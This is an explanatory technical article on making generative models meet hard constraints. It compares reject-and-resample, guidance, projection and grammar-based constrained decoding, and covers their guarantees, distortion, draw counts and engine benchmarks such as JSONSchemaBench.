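# Hard constraints in generative models: building them into generation versus filtering afterwards

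## What is a hard constraint, and how can a generative model be made to meet one?

A generative model is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from a large collection of examples and produces new ones that resemble them. The outputs may be text, images, molecules or the path of a robot arm. The model defines a probability distribution p over possible outputs and generates an output x by sampling from p.

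A hard constraint is a rule that no output may break. Many uses of generative models impose one. Code has to parse, a planned path has to miss the obstacles, and a software agent may call only the tools its operator has permitted. Training fits p to the examples, which usually makes forbidden outputs rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the constraint must be enforced separately. An engineer can build it into generation, so that the model never produces a forbidden output, or let the model generate freely and check its outputs afterwards.

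### How language models and diffusion models generate

A language model generates text in tokens, chunks about the length of a word or part of one. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) classifies this design as autoregressive, meaning that each step depends on the ones before it. The sampler never revises a token it has drawn, so an early token can rule out every ending that would meet the constraint, long before a violation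 appears.

A diffusion model, the usual choice for images and common for robot motion, generates by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples in growing amounts until only noise remains, and the network learns to remove it. To generate, the sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean sample, moves a small step towards that estimate and repeats. The estimate is an average over all the clean samples that could lie behind the noisy one (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026, *Predict-Project-Renoise*). The early steps settle the coarse layout and the late ones fill in detail. A flow-matching model, which is closely related, follows a learned velocity from noise to data, often with no further randomness. In both, a rough version of the whole output exists from the first step, but most rules describe clean data and make little sense for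 a half-noisy image.

### The feasible set and the conditional target

The feasible set C contains every output that satisfies the rule. A generator meets the hard constraint if every output it can produce lies in C. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) express this condition in terms of probability, requiring every output to which the generator gives a probability above zero to satisfy the rule. A soft constraint is a preference, which a method handles by making preferred outputs more likely. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, between guidance that improves a reward and constraints that aim to guarantee validity.

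*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example of how strict a hard rule can be. The rule required an identifier of 3 to 31 lower-case letters, digits or underscores, starting with a letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue". This renders the name faithfully but is infeasible because it starts with a digit. The procedure that decides whether an output is feasible is called the checker. The checker for this rule is exact, but one for a rule such as "contains nothing harmful" can make mistakes.

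Two quantities describe how the model and the rule fit together. The acceptance rate Z is the probability that an unconstrained sample from p falls in C. The conditional target is the model's own distribution restricted to C and rescaled to sum to one:

p(x | C) = p(x) · 1[x ∈ C] / Z,

where 1[x ∈ C] equals one for a feasible output and zero for any other. Suppose a model plans how a robot gets past a crate. It sends the robot round the left side with probability 0.45, round the right side with probability 0.05, and into the crate with probability 0.50. Then Z is 0.5, and the conditional target goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The nine-to-one ratio between the two safe routes survives. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that no other distribution on C keeps all such ratios.

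The formula fails when Z is zero, which happens even with ordinary rules. If the numbers in a continuous output must sum to exactly 100, a model that spreads its probability smoothly hits that total with probability zero. Mathematicians then define the conditional target using densities on the surface where the rule holds, and programmers accept a small tolerance. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, for instance, count a simulated solution of a physical equation as feasible when its violation score is at most 0.0004.

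### Two distances between distributions

Most methods that meet a constraint do not sample exactly from the conditional target. The gap between the distribution a method samples from and the conditional target is the method's distortion, and researchers measure it mainly in two ways.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions q and r over a list of outcomes, it equals ½ Σ |q(x) − r(x)|. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(q‖r) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/r(x)), the average, over samples from q, of the log of the ratio of their probabilities under q and r. It is zero only when q and r are identical, it has no upper limit, and swapping q and r generally changes its value.

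Take two planners that never hit the crate. One picks a side by tossing a fair coin, and the other always goes left.

| Planner | Left | Right | Total variation from target | KL(planner‖target) | KL(target‖planner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional target | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | infinite |

The planner that always goes left is the closer of the two to the target by total variation. But its KL divergence is infinite when the target is the first argument, because the target sometimes goes right and this planner never does. Readers therefore learn little from a low KL divergence reported in a paper unless they know the order of the arguments.

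Some shift away from the original p is unavoidable and is not counted as distortion. The conditional target differs from p by a total variation distance of 1 − Z and a KL divergence of −log Z, with the target as the first argument. For the crate, these are 0.5 and 0.69. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves that no distribution confined to C is closer to p in that KL divergence. Kim and colleagues treat the conditional target as the ideal for the same reason.

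### Why training, prompting and guidance guarantee nothing

Training a model only on examples that obey a rule does not guarantee that its outputs will obey it, because the model can reproduce the look of its data and still miss a property that every example shared. In *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025) adjusted four image collections so that every picture had the same overall brightness, then trained standard diffusion models on them. Between 99.9% and 100% of the generated images broke the brightness rule. An exact total is the least favourable case, for the reason given above, so the figure does not carry over to looser rules.

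Training can't guarantee that a language model meets a hard constraint, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. Kim and colleagues imagine a rule against the word "bad", where you sample many texts from a model, delete those that contain the word, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model will use the word less, but every text that was possible before remains possible. The same is true of fine-tuning on human preferences. Vieira and colleagues give a real example, in which language models assign some probability to ways of splitting text into tokens that their tokenizer can never produce and that therefore never appear in the training data.

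Developers can also add a penalty for violations to the training objective. In *Integration Matters*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) argue that a weakness of this approach is that it optimizes the model on states drawn from the training data, which can differ a good deal from the states the model passes through when it generates. They train on the model's own generation runs instead, which improves constraint satisfaction but doesn't guarantee it.

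Prompting, which means stating the rule in the model's instructions, is about as reliable as the model is at following instructions. In *The Format Tax* (2026), six open-weight models had to answer in formats such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. With prompting alone, 55.7% of the answers were valid on average, and individual models ranged from 36.1% to 77.6%. Verma gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a full data schema in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5% of attempts, or about one in thirty, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 66.1%. Better models clearly fail less often, but prompting them does not eliminate failures.

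Guidance is the counterpart for diffusion models. At each denoising step, the sampler pushes the sample in the direction that a second network, often a classifier, scores as more likely to satisfy the condition. In *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) define h as the probability that a partly denoised sample will end up in C if the model continues without guidance. They show that, in theory, pushing along the gradient of log h, scaled by the noise level, makes an accurate model sample from the conditional target, so every sample is feasible.

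Nobody has the exact h, though, so a network has to estimate it, and the sampler takes steps of finite size. Guo and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting error but don't eliminate it. The size of the push for each sample also matters. In experiments on small photographs, *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) found that making the push the same size for every sample, while keeping its direction and average size fixed, lowered constraint satisfaction by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, call the usual kind of guidance a "probabilistic incentive", which seems accurate.

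### Where a rule can act

Methods that aim to guarantee that a constraint is met differ in when they apply it, which determines how much information about the constraint they need.

| When the rule acts | Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each token | Masked decoding | Sets to zero the probability of every next token that cannot lead to a valid text, then rescales the rest | A test of whether an unfinished text can still become valid |
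| At each denoising step | Projection | Replaces a point by the nearest point of C | A way to find the nearest feasible point |
| Inside the network | Optimization layer | Computes the layer's output as the solution of a constrained optimization problem, and lets gradients pass through it | The rule as equations or inequalities that a solver can handle |
| On the finished output | Checking, followed by resampling, repair or blocking | Judges the complete output | A checker; repair also needs a way to fix faults |

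Checking afterwards (the last row) requires only a checker that answers yes or no, so it works for rules that nobody can write as a grammar or an equation, such as "the program passes its tests".

Researchers also sort methods by when they add computation. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) separates training-time methods, which need extra training but then sample at nearly normal speed, from inference-time methods, which work with an existing model and add computation to each sample. An optimization layer adds computation at both stages, since the network trains through the layer and the solver runs again for every output. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) includes projection and training penalties among its classes of method, though of these two only projection can enforce a hard constraint.

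### Three meanings of "filtering"

The phrase "post-hoc filtering" is confusing because it covers three different responses to a failed check. Guo and colleagues use it for reject-and-resample, in which the system discards a failed output and draws again from the same model, so any output it releases is an unaltered sample. Repair changes the failed output until it passes. Blocking releases nothing or substitutes a safe default. In a robot or a software agent, a shield is the component that checks each proposed action before execution and blocks any that fail.

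Verma's experiment includes a version of each. After a failed check, the system asked the model again, up to three more times, with the error message added to the prompt. This is not quite reject-and-resample, because changing the prompt changes the distribution the model samples from. Verma also repaired outputs with the most common fault, formatting marks around otherwise readable data. After the marks were stripped from 681 such outputs, 48.0% passed, and the rest had a second violation, usually a field that was too long. With Haiku 4.5, 24 of the 166 runs used up their attempts and ended with no answer.

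Removing stray formatting marks leaves the content unchanged, but other repairs do more damage. Li and colleagues show that the smallest change that makes a sample feasible can move it to a point that is very unlikely under the model, because the repair minimizes distance without accounting for probability. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism of post-processing in general.

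### Guarantee, distortion and cost

Three questions from Kim and colleagues make the methods comparable: whether all outputs satisfy the rule, how much of the original distribution is preserved, and how much computation the method needs when the model runs.

A guarantee always depends on conditions, such as an exact checker or a solver that converges, and it covers only released outputs. A system that blocks every output meets the guarantee, so the guarantee alone is not enough to judge a method. Distortion measures how far the output distribution is from the conditional target. Overhead includes model calls, solver time, extra training, delay and requests that end without an answer. Reject-and-resample has no distortion if the checker is exact, but it needs 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that a draw satisfies the constraint.

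Whether distortion matters depends on the use. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for test files that exercise as many parts of a database engine as possible. Valid files that all look alike would be nearly useless for this, as would a set of candidate molecules that all look alike. Guo and colleagues consider stress tests, in which a bank simulates extreme market movements. A method that samples crashes in the wrong proportions gives wrong estimates of risk. More generally, Vieira and colleagues prove that if real data always obey the rule, replacing a model by its conditional target reduces its KL divergence from the true distribution by exactly −log Z, however good or bad the model was.

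That theorem does not correct the model's relative probabilities among feasible outputs. If a model is nine times as likely to give a valid wrong answer as a valid right one, its conditional target has the same ratio. Often the user wants one good output rather than a faithful sample. The robot that always passes the crate on the left has an infinite KL divergence in one of the two directions, but its owner may be happy with it. *HardFlow* (2025) treats this case directly by looking for samples that satisfy the constraint and also have a low value on a stated objective, such as the length of a path.

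## What does reject-and-resample guarantee, and what does it cost?

Reject-and-resample, which statisticians call rejection sampling, draws complete outputs until one passes the checker. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its results are exact and only its running time is random. Everything below assumes an exact checker.

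### Why accepted samples are exact

Suppose the draws are independent and Z is above zero. To return a particular feasible output x on draw k, the procedure must fail on the first k − 1 draws, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1), and then draw x, which has probability p(x). Adding up over all k gives

P(return x) = p(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) / Z,

because the series in brackets sums to 1/Z. This is the conditional target. Infeasible outputs have probability zero, since the checker rejects them every time.

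The proof applies whatever the form of the rule or the design of the model, as long as every draw comes from the same p. In practice, p is the distribution the service samples from, which depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature zero the model always takes its most probable token, so resampling normally just repeats the rejected output. Adding the error message to the prompt before a retry changes p, so the proof no longer applies, although any output released still satisfies the rule.

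### How many draws it takes

If each draw is accepted with probability Z, the expected number of draws until one is accepted is E = 1/Z. This follows from E = 1 + (1 − Z)E, because the first draw always happens and, with probability 1 − Z, it is rejected and the procedure starts over. The probability that N draws all fail is (1 − Z)^N. At Z = 0.01, the procedure takes 100 draws on average, but the first 100 draws all fail about 37% of the time.

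| Acceptance rate Z | Average draws | Chance that 10 draws all fail | Draws needed to cut the chance of total failure to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.13 | 7.7 | 25% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90% | 688 |

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no number of draws makes success certain. The average number of draws needed is 1/Z. Since the KL divergence of the conditional target from p is −log Z, this average is the exponential of the divergence, and each extra unit of divergence multiplies it by about 2.7.

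Long outputs can require many draws because small risks compound. If each of 200 tokens is valid with probability 0.99, Z is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and getting a valid sample takes 7.5 draws on average. At 2,000 tokens, the average exceeds 500 million. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and calls such error sets "dense" because a long enough text almost certainly contains an error. A more accurate model can offset the extra length. If each token is valid with probability 0.999, Z for 2,000 tokens is about 0.14. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors are less evenly spread. If the checker can recognize an error in unfinished text, the system can abandon the draw early, which saves tokens without changing the distribution of accepted samples.

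Parys and colleagues measured how many draws plain resampling needs with small open-weight models. Database queries took an average of 2.06 draws each with Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Collecting 100 different molecules of a required chemical class took 793 draws, or about eight per molecule. For XML test files, fewer than 100 of 2,000 draws (5%) were valid. Adaptive rejection sampling, which avoids repeating known failures, needs fewer draws.

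The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and Z can differ greatly between prompts. Lipkin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for JSON documents that matched given schemas, and a single draw was valid 68.3% of the time. If Z had been 0.683 for every prompt, all ten draws would have failed for about one prompt in 100,000. Instead, 15.5% of prompts still had no valid document after ten draws. The failures evidently cluster on hard prompts, where Z is close to zero.

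Estimating the number of draws from an average pass rate therefore gives too low a figure. Suppose nine prompts in ten have Z = 1 and the tenth has Z = 0.001. The average pass rate is 90%, and dividing 1 by it gives 1.1 draws per prompt, but the true average is about 101.

Engineers usually can't calculate Z beforehand. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that even computing the probability that a text has a given length is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. But resampling works without knowing Z, and the share of draws that pass estimates it. If n draws all fail, Z is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

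### What a cap on draws does

Real systems stop after at most N draws. The chance of returning x within N draws is p(x) · [1 − (1 − Z)^N] / Z. Dividing by the chance that at least one draw succeeds, 1 − (1 − Z)^N, gives p(x)/Z again, so successful samples still follow the constrained distribution exactly, even when N = 1.

The cap does change the guarantee for the system as a whole, which now depends on what the system does after the last failure:

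- If it refuses to answer, it never breaks the rule, but it leaves a fraction (1 − Z)^N of requests unanswered.
- If it falls back on another feasible output, such as a fixed safe reply, it always answers and never breaks the rule. Its total variation distance from the conditional target is (1 − Z)^N times that of the fallback.
- If it releases the last draw anyway, it breaks the rule with probability (1 − Z)^N, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

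The choice affects 37% of requests at Z = 0.01 with a cap of 100, but only 0.1% at Z = 0.9 with a cap of three. Refusals fall mostly on the hardest prompts, so the answered prompts are, as a group, easier than the ones users sent, even though each answer is an exact sample for its own prompt.

### What the method needs

Reject-and-resample needs only a yes-or-no checker and the model's finished outputs, so it works with closed models offered only as online services. Constrained decoding on such a service depends on what the provider supports. In the tests for *The Format Tax*, it was available for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast only when the format was JSON, but users can still check XML outputs and resample the invalid ones. Even for JSON, providers accept only some schemas. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) submitted a résumé schema to the structured-output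 modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all three rejected it. When the same schema was put in the prompt instead, 26 of 42 attempts were valid.

Because the drafts are independent, they can be generated in parallel. Lipkin and colleagues generated ten JSON drafts as a batch on a graphics processor in 6.2 seconds on average, against 2.4 seconds for one. The batch still uses ten drafts' worth of tokens. However, a system that returns whichever valid draft finishes first favours short outputs. To stay exact, it has to wait for all the drafts and choose a valid one at random, or number the drafts beforehand and return the valid one with the lowest number.

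### Rules that leave almost nothing to accept

A continuous output meets an exact equation with probability zero, so Z = 0 and the procedure never stops. Allowing a tolerance makes Z positive but usually tiny. Suppose the numbers in an output should sum to 100, and the model's totals follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts totals within 0.01 of 100, Z is about 0.0016, so getting one accepted output takes about 627 draws on average. Making the tolerance ten times tighter multiplies the draws by ten. Meeting three independent equations of this kind at the original tolerance takes about 250 million draws. Inequalities are much easier to satisfy. A rule such as "stay at least ten centimetres from the crate" allows a whole region of paths, and a reasonable planner will often produce one of them.

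*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) examines a similar case in text, where each string must contain a symbol an exact number of times. The acceptance rate falls exponentially as that number moves away from the count the generator normally produces.

Reject-and-resample does just as badly with bans on common letters. Melcer and colleagues told Mistral 7B, an older small model, to write up to 200 tokens without a particular vowel. They printed results for ten randomly chosen prompts, and all ten unconstrained texts contained the forbidden letter.

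### How often current models comply unaided

Whether resampling is practical for structured data depends on how often models follow a schema without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) put the schema in the prompt and asked 21 models questions about short encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight Qwen3 models on web pages. Ferguson and colleagues gave PDF documents to six leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026) concerns a program that extracts data from grant notices.

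| Task | Model | Valid outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | Singh and colleagues |
| Encyclopedia passages | Median of 21 models | 97.5% | Singh and colleagues |
| Encyclopedia passages | GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | Singh and colleagues |
| Meeting transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | Singh and colleagues |
| Web pages | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 93.6% | Brach and colleagues |
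| Web pages | Qwen3 1.7B | 79.5% | Brach and colleagues |
| PDF documents, five schemas | Six leading models | 51% | Ferguson and colleagues |
| Financial reports, 369 fields | Same six models | 0% | Ferguson and colleagues |
| Grant notices, 41 fields | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | AI4RA |

The spread is wide because the tasks differ so much. Each financial report required about 24,400 tokens of JSON. To pass half the time at that length, a model can make only about one error per 35,000 tokens. Of the 42 attempts, 20 failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, and 19 returned nothing usable. Another 20 of the 103 invalid results across all five schemas occurred because Anthropic's service rejected the longest PDFs under a page limit, so redrawing would not have helped.

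The effect of nesting, where one record sits inside another, is less certain. Ferguson and colleagues got 27 valid outputs out of 30 from a schema six levels deep. Brach and colleagues also collected 93,695 logged extractions from real users in 2025, mostly with GPT-4o mini. In these, the share of valid outputs fell from 98% to 20% at seven or more levels of nesting. It fell to about 65% for schemas with 200 or more fields.

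More recent models fail less often on modest schemas. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), three models each classified 250 security findings, and the system asked the model to repair any answer that broke the schema. GPT-5.6 had no invalid first answers, Claude Sonnet 5 had three and GLM-5.2 had seven. These counts include the effect of any format enforcement by the providers, so they don't isolate the models' own accuracy in following the schema.

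A model can also have a very low pass rate because of a habit that has little to do with the difficulty of the task. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts in Verma's experiment failed, and every one began with a code fence, the formatting marks that set off a block of code. By the 3/n rule, the average Z was probably below 0.7%, so plain redraws would have been nearly useless. After the system returned the error message, 165 of the 475 second attempts still had the fence, but no later attempt did. In such a case, changing the prompt takes much less compute than continuing to redraw.

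An output can also pass the check and have the wrong contents. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.97% of the encyclopedia questions, but only 48.6% of its answers matched the reference in every field. Some of those mismatches are harmless, such as "USA" for "United States". Still, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) is right to separate invalid JSON from valid but wrong answers, because retries help only with the first.

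Resampling now takes little compute for short outputs with schemas of moderate size. A model that passes 97.5% of the time needs 1.03 draws on average, but only if its failures are spread evenly over prompts. Singh and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so their figures measure the share of prompts that pass on a single fixed answer and can't show whether failures are spread evenly. A developer can check by redrawing a few dozen failed prompts at a normal temperature. Resampling still takes a lot of compute for very wide schemas, outputs of tens of thousands of tokens, exact totals and bans on common letters.

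For long text, checking smaller pieces greatly reduces the number of tokens drawn. If a text has 200 tokens and each is valid with probability 0.99, redrawing the whole text until it passes takes about 1,500 tokens on average, while redrawing only the tokens that fail takes about 202. Masked decoding also avoids redrawing the whole text, because it rules out invalid tokens before each draw, but its outputs generally no longer follow the conditional target.

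## How does constrained decoding make invalid text impossible?

Masked decoding, which most papers call constrained decoding, crosses off every invalid token before the sampler draws one. A sampler could instead draw a token, check it and, if it is invalid, cross it off and draw again from the rest. Both methods give the final token the same distribution, but Guidance's *llg go brrr*, a guide by the developers of the llguidance engine, explains why masking is faster. Redrawing can, at worst, run through the whole vocabulary, and the model can't start on the next token until the redrawing ends. The list of valid tokens depends only on the text so far, so the main processor can compute it while the model runs on the graphics processor.

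For rules that a formal grammar can express, an engine can test exactly whether an unfinished text can still become valid.

### Regular expressions and context-free grammars

A formal language is a set of texts, such as all valid identifiers or all valid JSON documents. Here, the feasible set C is a formal language.

A regular expression describes a language as a pattern of characters, choices and repetitions. The identifier rule in Verma's experiment becomes `[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}`, meaning one lower-case letter followed by 2 to 30 letters, digits or underscores. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, can check text against such a pattern one character at a time. Each character moves it to another state, and if no move exists for that character, the text is invalid. The identifier needs 32 states, one for each number of characters read so far, from 0 to 31, and the text may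 end in any state from 3 upwards. "888_7th_avenue" fails at the first character because state 0 has no move for a digit.

A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets match if they can be nested to unlimited depth. If it has 100 states, then at least two of the texts consisting of 0 to 100 opening brackets must leave it in the same state. It then accepts the same continuations after both texts, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

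Context-free grammars can describe such nesting. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a set of rules that replace placeholder symbols step by step until only real text is left. In the grammar S → (S) | ε, the placeholder S becomes either a bracketed S or nothing (ε). For example, S can turn into (S), then ((S)), then (()).

A pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack, checks texts against a context-free grammar. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives each rule its own small automaton. When one rule refers to another, the pushdown automaton puts the place to return to onto the stack and removes it when the inner rule is complete. After "((", the stack holds two return points, each requiring a closing bracket.

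Parsing JSON requires a stack because its lists and objects can contain one another without limit. To enforce a particular schema, a program first translates it into a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a translation in which an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, a list becomes a rule that refers to itself, and alternatives get their own rules. A schema that limits the depth of nesting needs only a regular expression.

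### One decoding step

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the basic loop:

1. The parser reads the latest token and updates its state, which records the position in the grammar and the contents of any stack.
2. From that state, the engine computes the set A of allowed tokens, those after which some valid ending still exists. The end marker belongs to A only if the text is already complete and valid.
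3. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The engine applies the mask: it sets every score outside A to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero.
5. The sampler draws a token. If this is the end marker, generation stops. Otherwise the loop starts again.

Step 4 replaces the model's probabilities p by

q(v | text so far) = p(v | text so far) · 1[v ∈ A] / Σ p(w | text so far),

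where the sum runs over all tokens w in A.

Take an assistant that controls a water valve and can make only two tool calls, `{"valve":"open"}` and `{"valve":"closed"}`. The field is enumerated, meaning that the schema lists its permitted values. The user has written "shut the valve", and the text so far is `{"valve":"`. The next step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | In A? | After masking |
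|---|---|---|---|
| shut | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| closed | 0.24 | Yes | 0.60 |
| close | 0.08 | Yes | 0.20 |
| open | 0.06 | Yes | 0.15 |
| o | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the engine divides each token's probability by 0.40. (The table omits a few unlikely fragments, such as "cl", that A also contains.) The mask allows "close" because it can still become a permitted value. If the sampler draws "close", the next mask allows only "d" and longer tokens that start with "d" and continue correctly. If it draws "closed", the text still needs a quotation mark and a brace, after which the mask allows only the end marker.

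Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that this loop is sound. After every draw, the text can still be completed validly. The end marker becomes available only when the text is valid, so any text that reaches it belongs to the language. The sampler can't get stuck either, because vocabularies normally include each individual byte as a token, and one of these always continues the text toward a valid ending.

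The proof does not depend on the model's quality or the acceptance rate. An exact mask would have prevented the stray commas in Ferguson and colleagues' financial reports without any extra draws, although masking generally changes the relative probabilities of whole texts.

### Tokens that do not line up with the grammar

A grammar describes text as characters, but a model samples tokens, and token boundaries often don't line up with the grammar's. Guidance gives the example of `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, which the Llama tokenizer splits into 12 tokens. One of them, `","`, closes a string, separates two fields and opens the name of the second.

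A token can also end partway through a word of the grammar. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace a model that writes the operator `bvand` in pieces, beginning with "b" and "v". The kind of engine they use has a lexer, which groups characters into words, and a parser, which checks the order of the words. After "bv", the parser's state has not changed, because no word is complete. But the lexer's state limits the word to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, so the engine can allow "a", "l" or "o" next and block "x".

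To build a mask, an engine has to follow each token through the grammar character by character, and vocabularies typically have between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. An unoptimized version of XGrammar took 65.8 milliseconds per step to check the whole vocabulary this way on general JSON. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 6 milliseconds to generate a token on a fast graphics processor, so this kind of masking would slow it more than tenfold.

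### How engines compute masks quickly

Outlines, an open-source engine from 2023, computes its masks in advance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a compiler turns the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite automaton, and for each state it lists every token that keeps the text valid. During generation, finding a mask takes one table lookup. But the preparation is slow. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the median preparation time per schema ranged from 3.5 to about 8 seconds across five collections of schemas.

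A pushdown automaton has no such finite table, because its stack can grow without limit. XGrammar works around this because the top of the stack is enough to decide whether almost any given token is allowed. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current rule and continue into the text after it, since what may follow depends on the rest of the stack. For Llama 3.1 and general JSON, Dong and colleagues found 1,134 such tokens out of about 128,000. Precomputing which characters can follow each rule reduced this to 120. With these and other optimizations, the time per mask fell from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds. In a complete serving system, enforcing a schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request and from 9.0 to 9.2 for a batch of 16.

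llguidance computes masks during generation and needs almost no preparation. It stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the grammar requires a whole number, the engine accepts "1", "10" and "103", and when "1e" fails it skips every other token that begins with "1e". The lexer can decide most tokens alone, leaving the slower parser between 0.1% and 1% of them. Guidance reports averages of about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start on a new schema. By May 2025, OpenAI had switched its structured-output service to llguidance.

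Software agents are a harder case because each request may offer a different set of tools and therefore need a new grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. They could reuse 79.9% of the grammars' parts, but no complete grammar. Their engine therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and builds many of the other masks only when they are needed. In separate tests on function calls, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. End-to-end delay stayed within 6% of that of unconstrained generation. The engine can also let the model write ordinary text until it produces the tag that opens a tool call, and then apply that tool's grammar.

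*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a somewhat larger slowdown in a more recent test. On version 0.23 of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, a JSON constraint slowed two 8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. This was less than the paper had predicted, which was that the constraint would at least halve the number of tokens per second in batches of eight or more.

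### Why equivalent grammars can differ in speed

Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language give the same mask at every step, because a mask depends only on which beginnings can be completed into valid text. One grammar can still require more work than the other. The grammar S → aSb | ε, which describes some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, compiles to 8 states. The equivalent grammar S → aAb | ε with A → aAb | ε adds a redundant symbol and compiles to 15 states.

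The difference is much greater when a grammar can derive one text in many ways. The grammar S → aS | bS | ε describes every text made of a's and b's, and each text has exactly one derivation, so an engine does a constant amount of work per character. The grammar S → SS | a | b describes the same texts except the empty one, but it can split a text in two at any point and then split each part again. An engine that records all the splits must add t(t − 1)/2 entries at character t, or 499,500 at the thousandth character.

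Alpay and Senturk prove that no engine that keeps every derivation ready for retrieval can avoid this growth. The result does not apply to an engine that needs only the mask, which is trivial in this example because every token is always allowed. The equivalence theorem is more useful to a developer with a slow grammar, who can rewrite the grammar without altering the output distribution as long as its language stays the same.

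### How many real schemas do engines support?

Geng and colleagues' benchmark, JSONSchemaBench, contains 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. Each engine had 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 more to generate an output. The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and a separate validator checked the results. The table shows the share of all schemas for which the output was valid.

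| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI (own model) | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Timeouts account for much of Outlines' poor result. OpenAI's service accepted 9% of the largest schemas, and all its outputs for those were valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas, but 41% of those it accepted led to a valid output. On function calls, Guidance, the library for which llguidance was developed, was also faster than the unconstrained model, taking 6.4 milliseconds per token against 15.4. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, as it does for the first ten characters of the valve call, Guidance inserts the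 text without running the model.

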